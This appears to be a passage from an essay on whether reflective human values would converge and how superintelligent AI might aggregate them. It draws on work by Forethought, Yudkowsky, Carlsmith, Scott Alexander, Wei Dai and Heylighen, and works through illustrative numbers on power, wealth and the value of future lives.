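One hope is that the endpoints would differ little in practice, because people would soon run out of things to want for themselves and leave the rest of the universe for the welfare of other minds. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this argument in the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, which also discusses trade between people with different values.

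Suppose someone keeps x units of power and gives y units to others, where one unit is 10,000 watts, roughly what an American uses now. If she values the outcome at

ln x + wy

she keeps everything until she has 1/w units and gives away all the rest. Even if w is only one trillionth, she keeps just a trillion units. An equal share of the reachable universe's starlight is 5 × 10³² units, so she gives away all but two parts in 10²¹.

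This result depends on her concern for others being linear. If it is logarithmic too, she values the outcome at ln x + w ln y and gives away the fraction w/(1 + w) however rich she is. With w at 0.064 she gives 6%, about the share of their potential income that billionaires give now. She gives a larger share as she gets richer only if her concern for others levels off more slowly than her concern for herself, and nobody has ever been rich enough to show whether it does.

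Forethought accepts that most resources will probably go to whichever desires weaken most slowly as people get more of what they want, but doubts that these will be altruistic. Patient people may also come to own more because they save more. Altruists have a reason to be patient, but so does anyone who wants to spread an ideology, and people may make the main decisions before the savings have time to grow. Even if everyone wanted to help other minds, they would still have to decide how many to create and how well off each should be.

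### Whether people would agree

People today broadly agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought argues that they may not share the same basic values. Those goods help with almost any aim, so people who have all they need of them could still disagree about what to do next. Pressure to conform can also produce agreement. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church hard to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

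No one has reflected for very long, either. Forethought points out that two walkers who leave the same spot are bound to be close together after 10 metres, but not after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

Past moral progress offers some hope, but people today judge it by values that the same history gave them. Many reforms also succeeded because the people who suffered could protest, which chickens and digital minds designed never to complain cannot do. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient* describes a fairly confident belief, held a decade earlier, that extrapolated human values would include the welfare of all sentient beings, and that an AI system following them would therefore recognise factory farming as wrong. Yudkowsky's procedure starts from humans alone and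 lets their volitions determine whether to include chimpanzees, so the treatment of animals in other galaxies would depend on whether that belief is correct.

Superintelligent advisers could remove a lot of disagreement, since much of it comes from factual mistakes and bad logic. Each person might run billions of simulations of herself, each reflecting for millions of years. But she might not want to follow the simulations' advice. Someone might buy her partner a birthday present even if she suspects that, after ages of reflection, she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger. The simulations' arguments might also be as hard to explain to the original person as online privacy would be to a Sumerian priest.

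The AI system in Yudkowsky's proposal would avoid this obstacle by acting on its prediction without persuading anyone first. People would then have to live with conclusions they might hate. He expects something in any good future to horrify people now, as America in 2000 would have horrified people from 1800, including most abolitionists, so giving people alive today a veto might block real improvements. He still takes seriously the idea of a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

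Forethought's main argument is that if there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, reflection may lead people to believe them, but the truth may be so strange that people don't want to act on it. If there are no such facts, there is little reason to expect different people to reach the same conclusions after reflection. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best, and which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. Forethought also lists the exact mathematical form of diminishing returns among the questions left open, which is the same choice between value curves discussed earlier.

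This is a strong argument against exact agreement. Whether near agreement would be good enough depends on the further claim that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%.

### How the route affects the destination

Even one person's reflection may be hard to predict. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of her would value it. A robot programmed with an explicit goal of making paperclips would be simple to idealise, because an engineer could increase its knowledge without changing the goal. People have no such separate goal. Their wishes, habits and beliefs are tangled together, so the process that improves their knowledge also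 has to work out their values.

Carlsmith imagines an idealised self with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe wants a world filled with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. He can't explain the appeal, except to say warily that it's a bit like happiness. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him this would be a terrible mistake. Joe knows he would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he doesn't know whether the process would give him insight or turn him into a stranger.

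The order in which someone learns things might also change the values she ends up with. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel with no false statements or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. Someone who reads it early might judge every later argument from an egoist's point of view, while someone who reads it last might be able to resist it. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders in which to read 20 books. A random sample of them could show how often different orders lead to the same values, but someone would still have to choose the books.

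Carlsmith considers several ways to identify the right idealisation procedure and finds problems with each. Full information isn't enough, because facts don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. A person could use whichever procedure she prefers now, but she may be torn between several, and her preference could itself be a mistake. Using the procedure she would prefer after idealisation is circular. A brainwashed person may also approve of the brainwashing, so Carlsmith thinks self-approval is too easy to achieve to show that a procedure is right.

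These problems affect the choice between 10⁴⁵ lives for certain and a 10% chance of 10⁵⁸. Two people could disagree about it without either being wrong about any fact. One who gives most weight to simple principles may conclude that value is linear in the number of lives and take the gamble, while one who gives most weight to her horror of losing everything may conclude that it saturates and refuse.

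The result also depends on how the AI system combines different endpoints. Suppose one simulated self in a million ends up with linear value, and the rest with saturating value and k at one trillion. The selves would vote almost unanimously against the gamble. Adding up their values would favour the gamble, because the one linear self would gain about 10⁵⁷ while all the others together would lose less than 10¹⁸. Yudkowsky wants both numbers and strength of feeling to count, but he gives no formula for weighing them.

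Carlsmith still thinks reflection can rule out some values. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want him to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. A commenter on the essay suggests idealising in small steps, trusting each improved version of ourselves to choose the next step better than we could. The commenter expects this to work for urgent and obvious problems, such as the risk of extinction, but thinks hard questions about the best kind of idealisation will return after that. Carlsmith concludes that people will at some point have to decide what to value, because there will be nothing left to discover.

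### When notions of the good come apart

Many disagreements may stay hidden until people have the power to act on them. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) compares learning the meaning of "happiness" to training a classifier on examples, such as an unhappy prisoner and a happy millionaire. Several rules fit the examples, so one person may come to judge happiness by quality of life and another by positive emotion. In ordinary cases they will rarely notice the difference.

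Alexander thinks moral systems agree about everyday life for the same reason. He borrows Nassim Taleb's terms, calling familiar situations Mediocristan and those where the systems disagree Extremistan. For instance, if only pleasure matters, the best use of the universe might be to turn all of it into hedonium. Few people who think pleasure is good would expect that conclusion.

How much such a disagreement matters depends on how value increases with power. Suppose one group values bliss and another values satisfied preferences. Both want the same improvements until humanity uses a million times as much power as it does now, but each watt beyond that can serve only one group's aim. If the first group then controls all the starlight in the reachable universe, the second gets only the shared improvements. If value is linear in power, that is about 4 × 10⁻²⁸ of what it could have had. If value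 is the logarithm of power, measured in multiples of present use, it is 18%. If value levels off early enough, the second group loses almost nothing.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning conflict in ordinary lives too. On this view, the most meaningful life is a constant struggle for an important goal, and each gain in meaning brings an equal loss of positive emotion. An exactly equal loss seems unlikely, but even a weaker conflict would give people some practice choosing between the two. Someone who gives up an easy year for a hard project shows roughly what an ordinary amount of meaning is worth to her, but not what she would give up for a trillion times as much.

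### Universes larger than ours

After enough reflection, people might also decide that the galaxies within reach are a small part of what is at stake. Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a real universe. If Tegmark is right, some universes with far more computing power than ours probably contain simulations of our universe. People here might be able to influence those universes by exploiting a flaw in the computer running the simulation, or because its operators let them out from kindness or for company. Dai suggests that a future superintelligence could use some of our universe's resources to look for such opportunities.

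Dai also mentions an earlier argument that someone who holds the total view should have been willing to trade her influence in this universe for influence in much larger ones, so perhaps she should act as if she had already made the trade. She could then end up asking for no galaxies, even though she had seemed to want all of them. Dai acknowledges that someone with this view might reject the argument for various reasons.

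No experiment could check reasoning of this kind, and Dai worries that a single philosophical mistake could waste more value than our universe can hold. Dai therefore wants AI systems whose skill in philosophy keeps up with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' errors instead of accepting them.

Dai is "not sure" whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. The proposal is to get into a position to work out what to do, which is less demanding than paying the mugger. Thinking about the problem takes few resources at first, though a fanatical civilisation might never stop thinking.

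One commenter believes that nobody with a present-day brain should try to affect other universes, and that the task should be left to "a literal galaxy brain" confident in its philosophy. Galaxy Joe would qualify, but the ordinary Joe has more trouble trusting him than any other adviser.

### Whether human text already contains an answer

An AI system could rely on what people have already written instead of predicting what they would want after a million years. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models learn human values along with human knowledge. A model writes by choosing likely continuations, and people rarely write in favour of murder, so a model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation.

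Heylighen applies this to Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that turns people into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. Heylighen argues that a language model told to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, even if the technology existed, because nothing it learned makes that a plausible step. Heylighen allows a possible exception for models trained on commentaries about the thought experiment. The thought experiment is so well known that this exception may cover most large models.

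There is a reasonable case for extending this optimism to decisions about galaxies. The text contains much of the relevant argument, including Bostrom on delay, Parfit on population and the objections to both, and a model can draw on more of it than any one person could read. Learned common sense should also make a model less likely to fill galaxies with torture, even when given a clever argument for doing so.

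Common sense is less helpful with plans that ordinary writing doesn't cover. Heylighen claims only that learned values can deal with most common situations that people have discussed in writing. Serious authors have proposed turning nearly all matter into hedonium, dismantling the Sun, and putting a superintelligent guard on every probe, and people disagree about whether each plan is monstrous.

Ruling out monstrous plans also leaves too many others. A ban on torture and slavery would allow either 53,000 extremely happy minds or 3.7 × 10⁵⁷ slightly happy ones, and would allow using the stars' energy now or in a trillion years. On controversial questions, Heylighen expects a model to list different perspectives or, at best, combine them into a more nuanced view, and considers this pluralism a strength. Pluralism is a strength when people can read the list and choose, but a list of opinions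 about the Sun doesn't settle whether to take it apart, and combining them requires deciding how much weight each should have.

The writing on these subjects also comes from a small group of people, many of whom worked at the same Oxford institute or posted on the same two online forums. They disagree with one another. Mennen, for example, thinks value has a ceiling, while Wilkinson defends gambles that make sense only if value has no ceiling. If a model's answer matches one of these views, the reason may be that people quoted that essay more often.

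A capable model could judge the arguments on their merits instead of counting them. To do so, it would need standards for weighing simple principles against intuitions about particular cases. Carlsmith couldn't derive such standards from the facts. The model could take them from the text, but philosophers disagree about the standards too.

Developers could instead have a model carry out Yudkowsky's procedure. Existing text is good evidence of what people conclude after an afternoon or a career of reflection, but nobody has reflected for a thousand years, so the model would have to extrapolate from short reflections to very long ones. This is similar to extending a value curve from 3 million lives to 10⁴⁰. Developers could check the early part of the prediction by seeing whether people who study these questions for several years change their minds in the predicted direction. Success over several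 years would be weak evidence about the later part, because predictions that are close together at first can end up far apart.
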